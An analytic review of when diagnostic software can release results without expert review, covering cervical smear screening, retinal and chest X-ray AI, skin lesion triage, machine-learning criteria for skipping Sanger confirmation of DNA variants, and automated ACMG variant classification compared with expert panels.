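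FocalPoint scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It can mark up to the lowest-risk 25% of slides for "no further review", and the laboratory may file these as negative without anyone reading them. For each of the other slides, the microscope shows the cytoscreener ten selected fields of view. If any looks abnormal, the cytoscreener reads the whole slide. A rival machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, selects 22 fields on every slide but doesn't rank slides, so laboratories can't use it to file any unread.

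*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), the British trial of both machines, included 72,837 women screened in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The trial randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to a paired arm, in which staff read each slide both manually and with a machine's help. The worse result determined the woman's care. Women had a closer examination of the cervix if either reading showed a serious abnormality, or if it showed a mild one and they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer. The trial could therefore compare how much disease each method missed, using biopsies as the reference standard.

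The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or anything worse. Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading. It missed 83 cases that manual reading found, and found 31 that manual reading missed. Specificity was almost the same. Staff could read 60–80% more slides a day with the machines. The team modelled a lifetime of screening for 10,000 women and predicted 72 cancers with automation and 69 without. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that the faster reading did not justify the loss of sensitivity and recommended against introducing the technology.

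Most of the missed disease was on slides a person had looked at. When the team reviewed the disagreements, the machine appeared to have selected the wrong fields in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest, the abnormal cells were in the selected fields and the cytoscreener had overlooked them. Some of these cells were at the edge of a field, where a person scanning the whole slide would have seen them twice. Staff also found guided reading more monotonous, which may have dulled their attention.

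The trial rejected the arrangement that kept a person involved but judged the one without a person worth pursuing. FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides for no further review. Staff had read those slides manually anyway, and their readings showed that skipping review would have missed 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases. Kitchener and colleagues add that the figure falls below 1% if laboratories apply the option only to routine screening slides, as the FDA recommends. A low-risk ranking is less reliable for women already under investigation, because more of them have disease.

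HPV testing then reduced the role of cytology. The Dutch programme, for example, now tests for HPV first and uses cytology to sort the women who test positive. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, modelled whether computer assistance would pay for itself in that role. FocalPoint's maker, BD, still advertises the option to leave a quarter of slides unread.

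Newer software has also had large trials. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), a study of 0.7 million Chinese women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had called normal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all slides in a screening programme are normal.

### Retinal photographs

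Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and screening photographs show the damage before the patient loses sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to read these photographs, which made it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). A primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient needs an eye specialist. Patients with positive results see the specialist, so only negative results go unchecked by a doctor. In its authorisation trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2%, meaning it missed about one case in eight, and a specificity of 90.7%. Its maker accepts contractual liability for errors, which is rare. A second system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020.

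Recent results from routine care vary widely. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) looked back at 1,051 patients and found that the DAIRET system had missed no one with disease serious enough to refer. Only 25 patients had such disease, so DAIRET's true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. In a small Oslo pilot, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), EyeArt detected 89.7% of referable disease. At a community health centre in India, the system in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) detected 78.9% of referable disease but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

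The Indian study also showed that the software often missed the unreadable photographs it was supposed to send to a person. A human grader judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them in patients with cataracts. The software recognised only 8% of the 50 as ungradable and returned an answer for the others. Google's system was stricter than human graders, rejecting 20.9% of photographs to their 13.1% when tested at 45 Indian sites in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). Each extra rejection means another photograph or another appointment. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues also name missing and poor-quality images as a main obstacle in German clinics. A clinic choosing between systems should probably ask how each one handles unreadable photographs before it asks about sensitivity.

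### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first system to receive a European CE mark for reporting chest X-rays autonomously. It issues reports only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its use at a clinic in Kaunas that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, where it sorts X-rays from employee and driver check-ups.

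The main test of ChestLink used 1,529 X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* reports that the software's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. The software achieved this by clearing few X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the test.

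Even so, about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The set contained 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and a sensitivity of 99.1% leaves about ten of them among the 130 or so that the software cleared. Hospital patients are often ill, whereas *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that only 1–20% of chest X-rays from check-ups and screening show disease. If 5% did, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would clear about 266 normal X-rays for every 1,000 it read and miss about one abnormal X-ray for every 2,000, so roughly one cleared X-ray in 600 would be abnormal. The software suits the Kaunas clinic much better than it would suit an emergency department.

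Other systems clear more X-rays. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (2024), a British evaluation of a different product, reports that the software cleared 346 of 458 normal X-rays and 2 of 64 abnormal ones. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, one of them prospective, in which sensitivity stayed above 99% while specificity ranged from 28% to 67%. The share of work that the software removes varies much more across these studies than its miss rate.

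American regulators have recently taken smaller steps with chest X-rays. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth software that marks suspected abnormalities on the image (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). An Aidoc tool that drafts preliminary reports has only a designation meant to speed up its assessment (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Europe has extended autonomous reporting to mammograms, with a system called Vara gaining certification for normal breast screens in September 2026 (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026).

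### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious moles and other lesions. Two NHS hospital trusts used it to sort patients urgently referred by their family doctors for possible skin cancer. A person still gave a second read to lesions that DERM rated low-risk. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), the company argued that DERM had performed well enough for that second read to be dropped.

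DERM's targets were to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The company says DERM exceeded these targets. In its *Response* (2024) to critics, it says DERM continued to do so across about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS sites. In a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the company changed the algorithm partway through collecting the original data.

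The company also accepts that some attrition bias affected the figures. Its original data covered 14,500 patients but only 8,500 lesions with a confirmed outcome. If DERM and the second reader both dismissed a cancer and the patient never came back, the lesion had no confirmed outcome and the miss was not counted. These missing outcomes matter most for the low-risk lesions, which the company wants to release without expert review.

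### The pattern, and two cases that break it

For blood tests, smears and retinal photographs, the software answers a narrow question, such as whether a potassium value is plausible or whether an eye needs a specialist. It handles so many cases that a laboratory can tune its rules on real data and audit several hundred released results within days. Nearly all the results it releases are normal or close to normal. A person sees the suspicious ones and, if the checks work, the unreadable ones.

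There is also usually another chance to catch an error. A doctor who receives an odd blood result can repeat the test, and at the time of MAVARIC English women returned for screening every three or five years. This reduces the harm from an error, which raises the review threshold. It applies least to skin lesions, because a patient told that a mole is harmless may have no next appointment, and a melanoma can spread before anyone checks again.

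Chest X-rays are a clearer exception to the pattern. Whether anything is wrong in a chest is a very broad question, and Nash and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of a normal X-ray. An old rib fracture, for example, counts as abnormal in some studies but not in others. Even after a normal X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. Most hospital patients also have no repeat X-ray scheduled. ChestLink handles the broad question by leaving most X-rays to radiologists, so a narrow question doesn't seem to be required for automation, but it does seem to allow a larger share of the work to be automated.

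Favourable conditions do not guarantee release without an expert. Low-risk smears had a narrow question, huge volumes, regular rescreening and a large randomised trial that found few misses, yet the trial report only suggested more research. Permission can also depend on where the patient lives. ChestLink can clear a driver's check-up in Kaunas, but British medical radiation regulations require a human to sign the same report.

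## When does a detected DNA variant need a second test?

Before reporting a variant, genetics laboratories can either trust the software's call or confirm it with a second test, usually Sanger sequencing.

Laboratories confirm variant calls with a second test because a false call can look like the cause of a patient's disease. They set their software to keep doubtful calls, since a discarded one might be the real cause. Filters that remove common variants then miss many of the errors, because an error often looks like a rare variant. False insertions or deletions of a few letters (indels) are especially convincing, because real indels often disrupt the protein.

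Confirming a variant with a Sanger test costs at least $100, according to Holt, Kelly and colleagues in *Reducing Sanger confirmation testing through false positive prediction algorithms* (2021). Their laboratory, at the HudsonAlpha Institute in Alabama, reported about ten variants per patient, so confirming them all would cost about $1,000. Confirmation also delays the report, because staff have to set up a separate reaction for each variant.

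Two American professional bodies agreed in 2023 that laboratories should use a second test to confirm variants with significant clinical implications (MLO, *AMP offers evidence-based recommendations for next-generation sequencing germline variant confirmation*, 2023). They made an exception for calls that meet technical criteria "rigorously demonstrated" to be reliable, but such criteria are difficult to find.

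### Quality flags set by hand

Lincoln, Truty and colleagues (2019), in *A Rigorous Interlaboratory Examination of the Need to Confirm Next-Generation Sequencing-Detected Variants*, made the first large-scale attempt to determine when a detected variant needs a second test. They combined results from over 80,000 patient samples at two American laboratories with results from five reference genomes, whose variants are largely known. This gave them about 200,000 variant calls known to be true or false. Of these, 1,662 were false, and only 169 of the false calls came from patients.

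The team examined about two dozen quality measures, such as how many DNA fragments cover the position and what share of them carry the change. They turned each measure into a yes-or-no flag using cut-offs chosen by hand. An algorithm then selected flags until every false call had at least one of them.

No single measure was enough to separate false variants from true ones. In one laboratory's reference data, a cut-off on the software's quality score caught only 56% of false single-letter variants and flagged 17% of true ones. The combined flags caught every false call, but at the first laboratory they also marked 4.1% of patients' true single-letter variants and 6.7% of true indels (small insertions or deletions). At the second laboratory, which removed fewer bad calls beforehand, they marked 13.2% and 15.4%.

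A variant's past record did not reliably show whether a new call was correct. Of the variants that the first laboratory had called more than once, and wrongly at least once, about half had also been called correctly in another sample or run. New York State's guidelines at the time let a laboratory stop confirming variants in a gene after ten confirmed positive samples, which would let such errors through. Small data sets were also unreliable for choosing flags. With only 50 false calls to work from, the team chose flags that missed some false indels in every trial run and some false single-letter variants in 71% of runs.

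Van den Akker, Mishne and colleagues (2018), in *A machine learning model to determine the accuracy of variant calls*, trained a model for a 30-gene cancer test. It rated 6,622 of 7,179 variants as reliable, and Sanger sequencing confirmed all 6,622. But about 7% of the 7,179 calls were false, far more than in most other studies. Lincoln and colleagues suspected that weak filtering had left in many obvious errors, which are easy to catch. Training the model also required thousands of past Sanger results, which a laboratory with a new test doesn't have.

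### Training on genomes with known answers

HudsonAlpha's method, called STEVE, doesn't need past Sanger results. The laboratory sequences reference genomes from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that has established which variants a handful of people carry across most of their DNA. HudsonAlpha sequenced DNA from five of these people, including one person's three times. It called variants with its usual software, then used a comparison program to label each call true or false. This produced more than 24 million true calls and 137,000 false ones.

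The laboratory then sorts the calls into six groups by variant type and genotype (whether one copy of the chromosome has the change, both copies have it, or each copy has a different change). It trains a separate model for each group, using the quality measures directly instead of flags. It uses half the calls for training and half for the final test. During training, it repeatedly leaves out one sequenced sample and tests the model on it, to imitate a new patient's sample.

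HudsonAlpha wanted each model to catch 99.5% of false calls. It also required the catch rate minus two standard deviations to be at least 99%, to allow for differences between samples. If no model passes for a group of variants, they all get a confirmatory test. This happened with one rare group, which had only 45 false calls for training.

| Variant type and genotype | False calls caught | True calls flagged |
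|---|---|---|
| Single-letter, one copy (heterozygous) | 99.6% | 12.2% |
| Single-letter, both copies | 99.8% | 17.4% |
| Single-letter, different change on each copy | no model passed | all confirmed |
| Indel, one copy (heterozygous) | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| Indel, both copies | 99.5% | 55.2% |
| Indel, different change on each copy | 99.6% | 54.2% |

A true heterozygous indel is more than three times as likely to get an unnecessary test as a true heterozygous single-letter variant. Catching the last few false calls also requires many more unnecessary tests. When the team aimed to catch 100% of false calls, the model flagged 88% of true heterozygous single-letter variants for a second test, so it saved very little testing.

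The number of variants flagged also depends on the software that makes the calls. Holt and colleagues tried a second pipeline that made three times as many false calls. With the target back at 99.5%, the models flagged only 1.6% of true heterozygous single-letter variants, because the false calls were easier to recognise. The team recommends that laboratories build new models for each pipeline, and also when they switch from blood to saliva samples.

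### What two false calls can prove

HudsonAlpha next compared the models' predictions with Sanger results for 232 variants from 26 patients. Only two of the calls were false. The models flagged both, along with about 15% of the true calls.

Catching two out of two false calls is weak evidence that the models are reliable, because a model that catches only 22% of false calls would do the same about one time in twenty. If just under 1% of reported variants are false, as in this group, about 0.8% of the variants passed by such a model would be false, which is about twice the strict review threshold of 0.37% in the earlier surgery example. Both false calls were also indels, so the comparison did not test whether the models catch false single-letter variants in patients.

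Two more reference genomes that the team kept out of training provide better evidence. The models caught 331 of the 332 false calls in their exons. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, and this estimate applies only to regions where the correct call is known.

### The stakes rule

In routine use, HudsonAlpha used the models to decide whether a variant needed a Sanger test only where an error would do less harm. It always ran Sanger tests on primary findings, which bear on the illness for which the patient was tested, and on actionable secondary findings, which could lead to treatment. A false result of either kind could lead to the wrong treatment, and a false primary finding could also end the search for the real cause of the illness.

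Drug-response findings and carrier findings, where only one copy of a gene is damaged, got a Sanger test only if the model rated the call as uncertain or no model had passed for their group.

The first 31 patients under this rule had 306 reportable variants. HudsonAlpha ordered Sanger tests for 48 because the stakes were high and for 6 because no model covered them. The models flagged 36 of the remaining 252 for testing and passed the other 216. The laboratory therefore ordered 90 Sanger tests instead of 306, a 71% reduction that saved about $700 per patient.

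Staff still reviewed the 216 variants by inspecting the sequenced fragments behind each call on a screen. The saving is in laboratory tests, and the study does not report how long inspection took. Nobody ran Sanger tests on these variants, so the number of false calls among them is unknown.

The stakes rule added 24 tests, at a cost of only about $77 per patient, to check the results most likely to change treatment. HudsonAlpha ordered 90 tests, and would have ordered 66 if it had relied on the models alone for every variant.

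HudsonAlpha was less cautious and did not require a second test for every variant outside the regions where the reference genomes provide answers, although the models had learned nothing from those regions. A third of the 252 lower-stakes variants were outside them. Testing all of these would have raised the share of variants tested from 29% to 54%. Holt and colleagues recommend that other laboratories start with this stricter rule.

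Calling carrier results low-stakes is a judgement, since a false result could affect a couple's decisions about having children. Guidance on tumour testing considers stakes as well as uncertainty. According to *How to Read a Next-Generation Sequencing Report for AML and MDS*, it recommends a second test when a result is ambiguous, is close to the detection limit or would immediately affect treatment.

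### The 2025 bypass pipeline

*Determination of high-confidence germline genetic variants in next-generation sequencing through machine learning* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system developed at Labcorp, a large American laboratory company. The system covers only heterozygous single-letter variants in exomes. The team trained five kinds of model on the Genome in a Bottle samples and used the best in a two-tier pipeline that selects which calls can skip confirmation. The pipeline also has guardrails, which are quality limits applied in addition to the models' predictions.

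Within the reference regions, 99.9% of the calls that the Labcorp pipeline passed were true. It held back 98% of the false calls, missing about one in 50, compared with about one in 240 for STEVE's model on the same type of variant. The comparison is rough because STEVE's figure comes from whole genomes. The Labcorp pipeline also made no errors on 93 further variants from patients and cell lines, though a pipeline with an error rate of about 3% could produce the same result.

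In *Determining and Validating Germline Variant Confirmation Criteria* (2023), Lincoln, Farwell Hagman and colleagues suggest how many variants such a check should include, with no errors among the calls that would skip confirmation. They suggest 60 for a test of one small gene, 300 for a diagnostic test of the breast cancer genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, and 2,200 for a 200-gene panel. Larger tests need more because every extra stretch of DNA is another chance for an error. Even at these sizes, the data could not rule out that about one positive report in seven is false.

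By that standard, 93 variants are too few for an exome, so Labcorp's case depends on the reference genomes, which contain many single-letter variants but few indels in the coding parts of genes. The 2023 white paper advises laboratories to always confirm variants of any class for which they lack enough data.

Laboratories still follow very different policies. Helix, an American sequencing company, confirms every variant before reporting it, but for simple variants a person does this by looking at the sequenced DNA fragments. The rare-disease laboratory in *A genomic strategy for precision medicine in rare diseases* (2025) used Sanger sequencing to check potentially harmful variants covered by fewer than 20 fragments.

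In *MCPH1 and DNA Damage Response Pathway Genes as Candidate Susceptibility Loci* (2026), Sanger sequencing confirmed all 20 of the laboratory's small variants. The laboratory also found a copy number variant, a missing or extra stretch of DNA, which Sanger sequencing can't confirm. It reported this variant without a second test, although it was probably the least certain finding.

### Should laboratories stop confirming good calls?

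*Sanger sequencing is no longer always necessary based on a single-center validation* (Arteche-López, Ávila-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Madrid hospital used Sanger sequencing as a second test for 1,079 high-quality variants, which were single-letter changes and small insertions or deletions. High-quality calls had passed the software's filters, scored at least 100 for quality, and had at least 20 DNA fragments covering the position, with at least 20% of them carrying the change. The second test confirmed all 1,079 variants, so the error rate for such calls is probably below about 0.3%. Geneticists had already inspected each call on a screen, so this result applies to software and human inspection together.

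The Sanger tests were wrong more often than the original calls. In eight samples, the first Sanger test missed a variant that was present. In two more, it showed a variant on both copies of the chromosome that was probably on only one. If the hospital had treated the first Sanger result as final, it would have discarded eight true findings and no false ones. Under the 2023 recommendations, laboratories should investigate such disagreements instead of assuming that either method is right.

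Sanger testing did reveal four samples that were mixed up or contaminated. A variant's quality score can't detect this kind of error, because the call may be accurate but belong to the wrong person. After dropping routine confirmation, the hospital still checks identity by comparing each patient's recorded sex with the DNA, which catches at least half of mix-ups, and by running Sanger tests on at least four samples per sequencing run.

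The main objection to dropping confirmation is that some parts of the genome are hard to read. *Improving the filtering of false positive single nucleotide variations* names repeats and duplicated regions as particular problems, because software can align a short fragment to the wrong place. For example, the gene *PMS2*, in which harmful variants raise the risk of bowel cancer, has a near-copy called *PMS2CL*. Helix therefore confirms every variant in the end exons of *PMS2* with a method that reads much longer stretches of DNA, and it leaves these exons out of its screening tests.

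When Lincoln and colleagues did their 2019 study, the correct sequence was not reliably known for about 10–12% of each reference genome. At their first laboratory, 7% of the single-letter variants reported to patients and 15% of the indels lay in such regions. They concluded that laboratories should confirm all variants in these regions, even those with good quality scores. A high success rate elsewhere is little reassurance, because many clinically important genes lie partly in these regions.

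The Madrid hospital largely accepts this objection. It still confirms variants that its geneticists find doubtful because of a long run of one DNA letter or a near-copy of the gene. It also confirms all prenatal results, low-quality calls that fit the patient's disease, and copy number variants. One of 23 copy number variants had proved false. The evidence supports skipping Sanger tests for high-quality single-letter calls in well-understood regions, provided the laboratory has tested its own cut-offs and has another way to catch sample mix-ups. The evidence for skipping them is weaker for indels and lacking for the hard regions.

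A laboratory can reach perfect agreement with Sanger sequencing by discarding every doubtful call, but it will also discard some true variants. Lincoln, Hambuch and colleagues tested nine sequencing workflows on a specimen containing 23 difficult variants, and only three workflows detected them all. Confirmatory testing can't recover the missed variants, because a laboratory only confirms variants that its software has called.

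## Can software classify variants and draft reports without an expert?

A second test can show that a variant is in the patient's DNA, but not whether it is harmful. To decide that, the laboratory gathers evidence and places the variant in one of the five classes. Much of this work is looking things up and adding, which software does in a fraction of a second. But the deciding evidence is often in a relative's blood sample or a clinic letter, which the software can't access.

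### How points add up to a class

Tavtigian and colleagues turned the ACMG/AMP rules for combining evidence into a point system. Evidence of harm adds 1 point if it is supporting, 2 if moderate, 4 if strong and 8 if very strong. Evidence against harm subtracts the same amounts. A variant with a total of 10 or more is classified as pathogenic, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 as uncertain, −1 to −6 as likely benign, and anything lower as benign.

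The system starts from a 10% chance that the variant is harmful, and each point roughly doubles the odds. Six points bring the chance to 90%, and ten to 99%.

As an invented example, suppose a child with epilepsy has a missense variant, which swaps one building block of a protein for another.

| Evidence | Points | Total | Chance of harm | Class so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from population databases | +1 | 1 | 19% | uncertain |
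| High score from a prediction model | +2 | 3 | 50% | uncertain |
| Neither parent has the variant | +4 | 7 | 95% | likely pathogenic |
| Symptoms closely fit the gene's disease | +1 | 8 | 97% | likely pathogenic |
| Published experiment shows a damaged protein | +2 | 10 | 99% | pathogenic |

Software that has only the child's DNA can fill in just the first two rows. That gives the variant 3 points, which means even odds that it is harmful. The Pittsburgh boy's *ATP1A3* variant stayed in the same class until his father's sample arrived.

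The 28 criteria divide roughly as follows. The codes are the ones that laboratories use in their reports.

| Evidence | Criteria | Can software fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| How common the variant is, and whether healthy people carry it | BA1, BS1, BS2, PM2 | Yes, from population databases |
| Type and position of the change | PVS1, PM1, PM4, PP2, BP1, BP3, BP7 | Yes |
| Prediction scores | PP3, BP4 | Yes |
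| Known harmful change at the same place in the protein | PS1, PM5 | Yes, from classification databases |
| Laboratory experiments | PS3, BS3 | Only if the results are in a database; otherwise someone reads the papers |
| More common in patients than in other people | PS4 | Seldom; needs counts of cases, often from papers |
| New in the child | PS2, PM6 | No; needs both parents' DNA |
| Whether affected relatives carry it | PP1, BS4 | No; needs relatives' DNA and medical histories |
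| Whether a second variant is on the other copy of the gene | PM3, BP2 | No; usually needs family DNA |
| Fit with the symptoms, or another cause already found | PP4, BP5 | No; needs clinical detail |
| Another laboratory's classification | PP5, BP6 | Yes, but experts have withdrawn these criteria |

In *HerediVar and HerediClassify*, Katzke, Doebel and colleagues (2025) describe German software for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer that automates 19 of the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria for classifying variants. They add that a person still has to assess the papers that literature-search tools find on a variant.

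Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues (2025), in *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1*, also automate 19 criteria, though not the same ones, and some use rough substitutes. For laboratory experiments, BIAS-2015 counts the papers that text-mining software has linked to the variant and gives more weight to a higher count, but the count doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. When it has no data on how often patients carry a variant, it uses rarity in a population database instead. Rarity already earns points under another criterion, so the same fact can count twice.

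### Which disagreements could hurt a patient?

*A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* (Mitev, 2026) grades disagreements about a variant's classification by how much they would change a patient's care. Confusing pathogenic with likely pathogenic rarely matters, because doctors usually act on both. Confusing either with uncertain can change treatment. The most serious disagreements are between the pathogenic and benign sides.

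The harm also depends on the type of error. If software rates a harmful variant as uncertain, an analyst may still find the missing evidence, so the error mostly causes delay. Without an analyst, the patient misses the diagnosis. If software rates an uncertain variant as pathogenic, a woman might have her ovaries removed unnecessarily. A harmful variant rated benign is the hardest error to notice, because laboratories leave benign variants out of the report and nobody has a reason to look again.

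### What the comparisons with experts found

*Evaluating seven bioinformatics platforms for tertiary analysis of genomic data*, a study from a Spanish hospital, tested seven commercial platforms on 24 variants that explained the illnesses of 20 patients. The best platform, Franklin, gave exactly the same class as the hospital's geneticists for 18 variants (75%). The worst, CentoCloud, did so for 10 (42%).

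Four of Franklin's six mismatches only swapped pathogenic and likely pathogenic, so two of the 24 variants had a mismatch that could affect care. CentoCloud had nine such mismatches, eight of them on variants it rated uncertain. The platforms' ratings also differed from one another. The geneticists had rated one missing stretch of chromosome 15 likely pathogenic, while three platforms rated it pathogenic, one uncertain and two benign.

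All 24 variants were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, and a program that rated every variant pathogenic would have had no serious mismatches.

Katzke and colleagues' comparison is much larger and includes benign variants. They compared HerediClassify's classifications of 2,396 variants with those agreed by an expert committee of the German hereditary cancer consortium. The software classified 77% of the pathogenic variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and 79% of the benign variants as benign or likely benign. It identified only 10% of the likely pathogenic variants and classified 88% as uncertain.

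The team blames this on a lack of data that software can read. That fits the point system, since losing a little evidence can drop a variant below the threshold for likely pathogenic. In the invented example, losing only the parents' DNA takes the child's variant from 8 points back to 4.

HerediClassify rated 11 variants benign or likely benign that the committee had rated pathogenic or likely pathogenic. These were 0.5% of all the variants but a larger share of the harmful ones, because the total includes many harmless variants. Nine of the errors occurred because the cut-offs for how common a harmful variant can be were too strict for genes that raise cancer risk only moderately. Many carriers of harmful variants in these genes stay healthy, so the variants are more common. In the other two errors, both in the gene *PALB2*, the software combined two weak pieces of evidence against harm.

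HerediClassify assesses each variant twice, once for its effect on the protein and once for its effect on splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message. For the comparison, the team merged the two results and let a definite class override an uncertain one. Eight of the 11 variants were uncertain on the protein assessment and likely benign on splicing, so they were wrongly classified as likely benign. A laboratory could prevent these errors by sending such split results to an analyst.

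BIAS-2015 did about as well on a broader set of genes. Eisenhart and colleagues tested it on 8,703 variants in 126 genes, using classes set by the expert panels of ClinGen, an American programme that curates evidence on genes and variants. BIAS-2015 found 74% of the pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants and 80% of the benign or likely benign ones, compared with 64% and 54% for an older tool, InterVar. About 18% of the variants that BIAS-2015 placed on the pathogenic side, and about 12% of those it placed on the benign side, did not belong there according to the panels.

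Even these figures probably overstate the software's performance. The developers adjusted some of its cut-offs using the same ClinGen variants they tested it on. BIAS-2015 also uses existing classifications in ClinVar, a public database, as evidence, and treats an expert panel's verdict there as decisive. Since all the test variants were in ClinVar, the software could sometimes look up the answer. Eisenhart and colleagues reply that it used such entries for only 2,000 to 3,000 of the 8,703 variants, but that is still roughly a quarter to a third.

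In *Comprehensive evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based variant classification tools*, Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 151 solved cases to check how high each tool ranked the gene responsible. This is a separate task from classification, because a tool could classify the right variant correctly and still rank it low if many others received the same class. Of the 22 tools they found, they rejected one for a bias toward rating variants benign, and eight others were unavailable or failed to run. A laboratory that builds its workflow around such software needs a plan for when it stops working.

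### Turning a prediction score into evidence

AlphaMissense, a model from Google DeepMind, gives missense variants a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores suggesting harm. Its developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564. Clinical reports use the same term differently, to mean at least a 90% chance that the variant causes disease, based on several kinds of evidence.

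Calibration estimates how much evidence a score provides. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) used variants with known classes from the 2019 version of ClinVar. For each AlphaMissense score, they estimated the chance that a variant with a similar score was pathogenic, allowing for how rare pathogenic variants are. They found the scores at which this chance was high enough to earn 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples and set stricter cut-offs where the estimates varied. They checked the results on variants that ClinVar added later.

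| AlphaMissense score | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.990 or more | +4 |
| 0.972–0.989 | +3 |
| 0.906–0.971 | +2 |
| 0.792–0.905 | +1 |
| 0.170–0.791 | 0 |
| 0.100–0.169 | −1 |
| 0.071–0.099 | −2 |
| 0.070 or less | −3 |

A variant that scores 0.7 gets the developers' "likely pathogenic" label but no points. Even a score near the maximum earns only 4 points, 2 fewer than a likely pathogenic classification requires, so a variant can't reach that class on the model's score alone.

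ClinGen also tells laboratories to choose one prediction tool in advance, for the whole laboratory or for each gene. Otherwise an analyst could try several and keep the most convincing score. By default, BIAS-2015 instead combines several predictors and raises the strength of the evidence when they agree, but users can switch it to a single predictor.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *Discordance between a deep learning model and clinical-grade variant pathogenicity classification* that AlphaMissense's predictions disagreed with clinical classifications in a group of patients with rare diseases. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, the model called 116 of 1,576 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants benign (about 7%) and about 60% of 4,085 uncertain variants pathogenic. In *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense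 variants in the diagnostic setting*, a smaller study of nerve and muscle disease, it called 62% of 21 uncertain variants pathogenic but recognised only 69% of 45 pathogenic ones. Its typical scores for the pathogenic and uncertain variants in that study did not differ significantly.

Some of those uncertain variants may be harmful, but probably not 60% of them. When laboratories gather enough evidence to reclassify an uncertain variant, they downgrade it to benign or likely benign 75–95% of the time, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026).

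One reason for the errors is that a variant can damage a protein without causing disease. *Making sense of missense* gives the example of *CPA1*, a gene for a digestive enzyme. Some variants in it cause inflammation of the pancreas, but losing the enzyme's main function does not. AlphaMissense often rated variants that only weakened the enzyme as pathogenic. In another gene, *IRF6*, experiments had shown 18 variants to be benign, and AlphaMissense called 15 of them pathogenic. A calibration averaged over many genes can't correct for this, so someone has to know how variants in each gene cause disease.

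### Did the BRCA classifier already have the answers?

Nizamuddin, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report the strongest agreement with experts in *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance*. They trained a model on about 51,000 ClinVar variants with well-reviewed classifications, then tested it on 7,446 *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants classified by ENIGMA, an international expert consortium. The model agreed with ENIGMA on 98.8% of them.

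Many of the ENIGMA set's classifications were probably in the training data, although Nizamuddin and colleagues describe the set as completely independent of it. ENIGMA is ClinGen's expert panel for these two genes. ClinVar includes such panels' classifications among its most trusted entries, and the training data included entries of that kind. The team confirmed that its training data shared no variants with a test set of held-back ClinVar entries, but it describes no such check against ENIGMA's list, so the extent of the overlap is unknown.

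The test was cleaner for the 671 variants that ClinVar listed as uncertain. The team had kept all uncertain variants out of training, so the model can't have learned the answers for these from ClinVar. Agreement on them fell to 89.6%, and the model put 10 on the wrong side and left 60 undecided. It put only 11 of all 7,446 variants on the wrong side, so all but one of those errors were in this 9% of the test.

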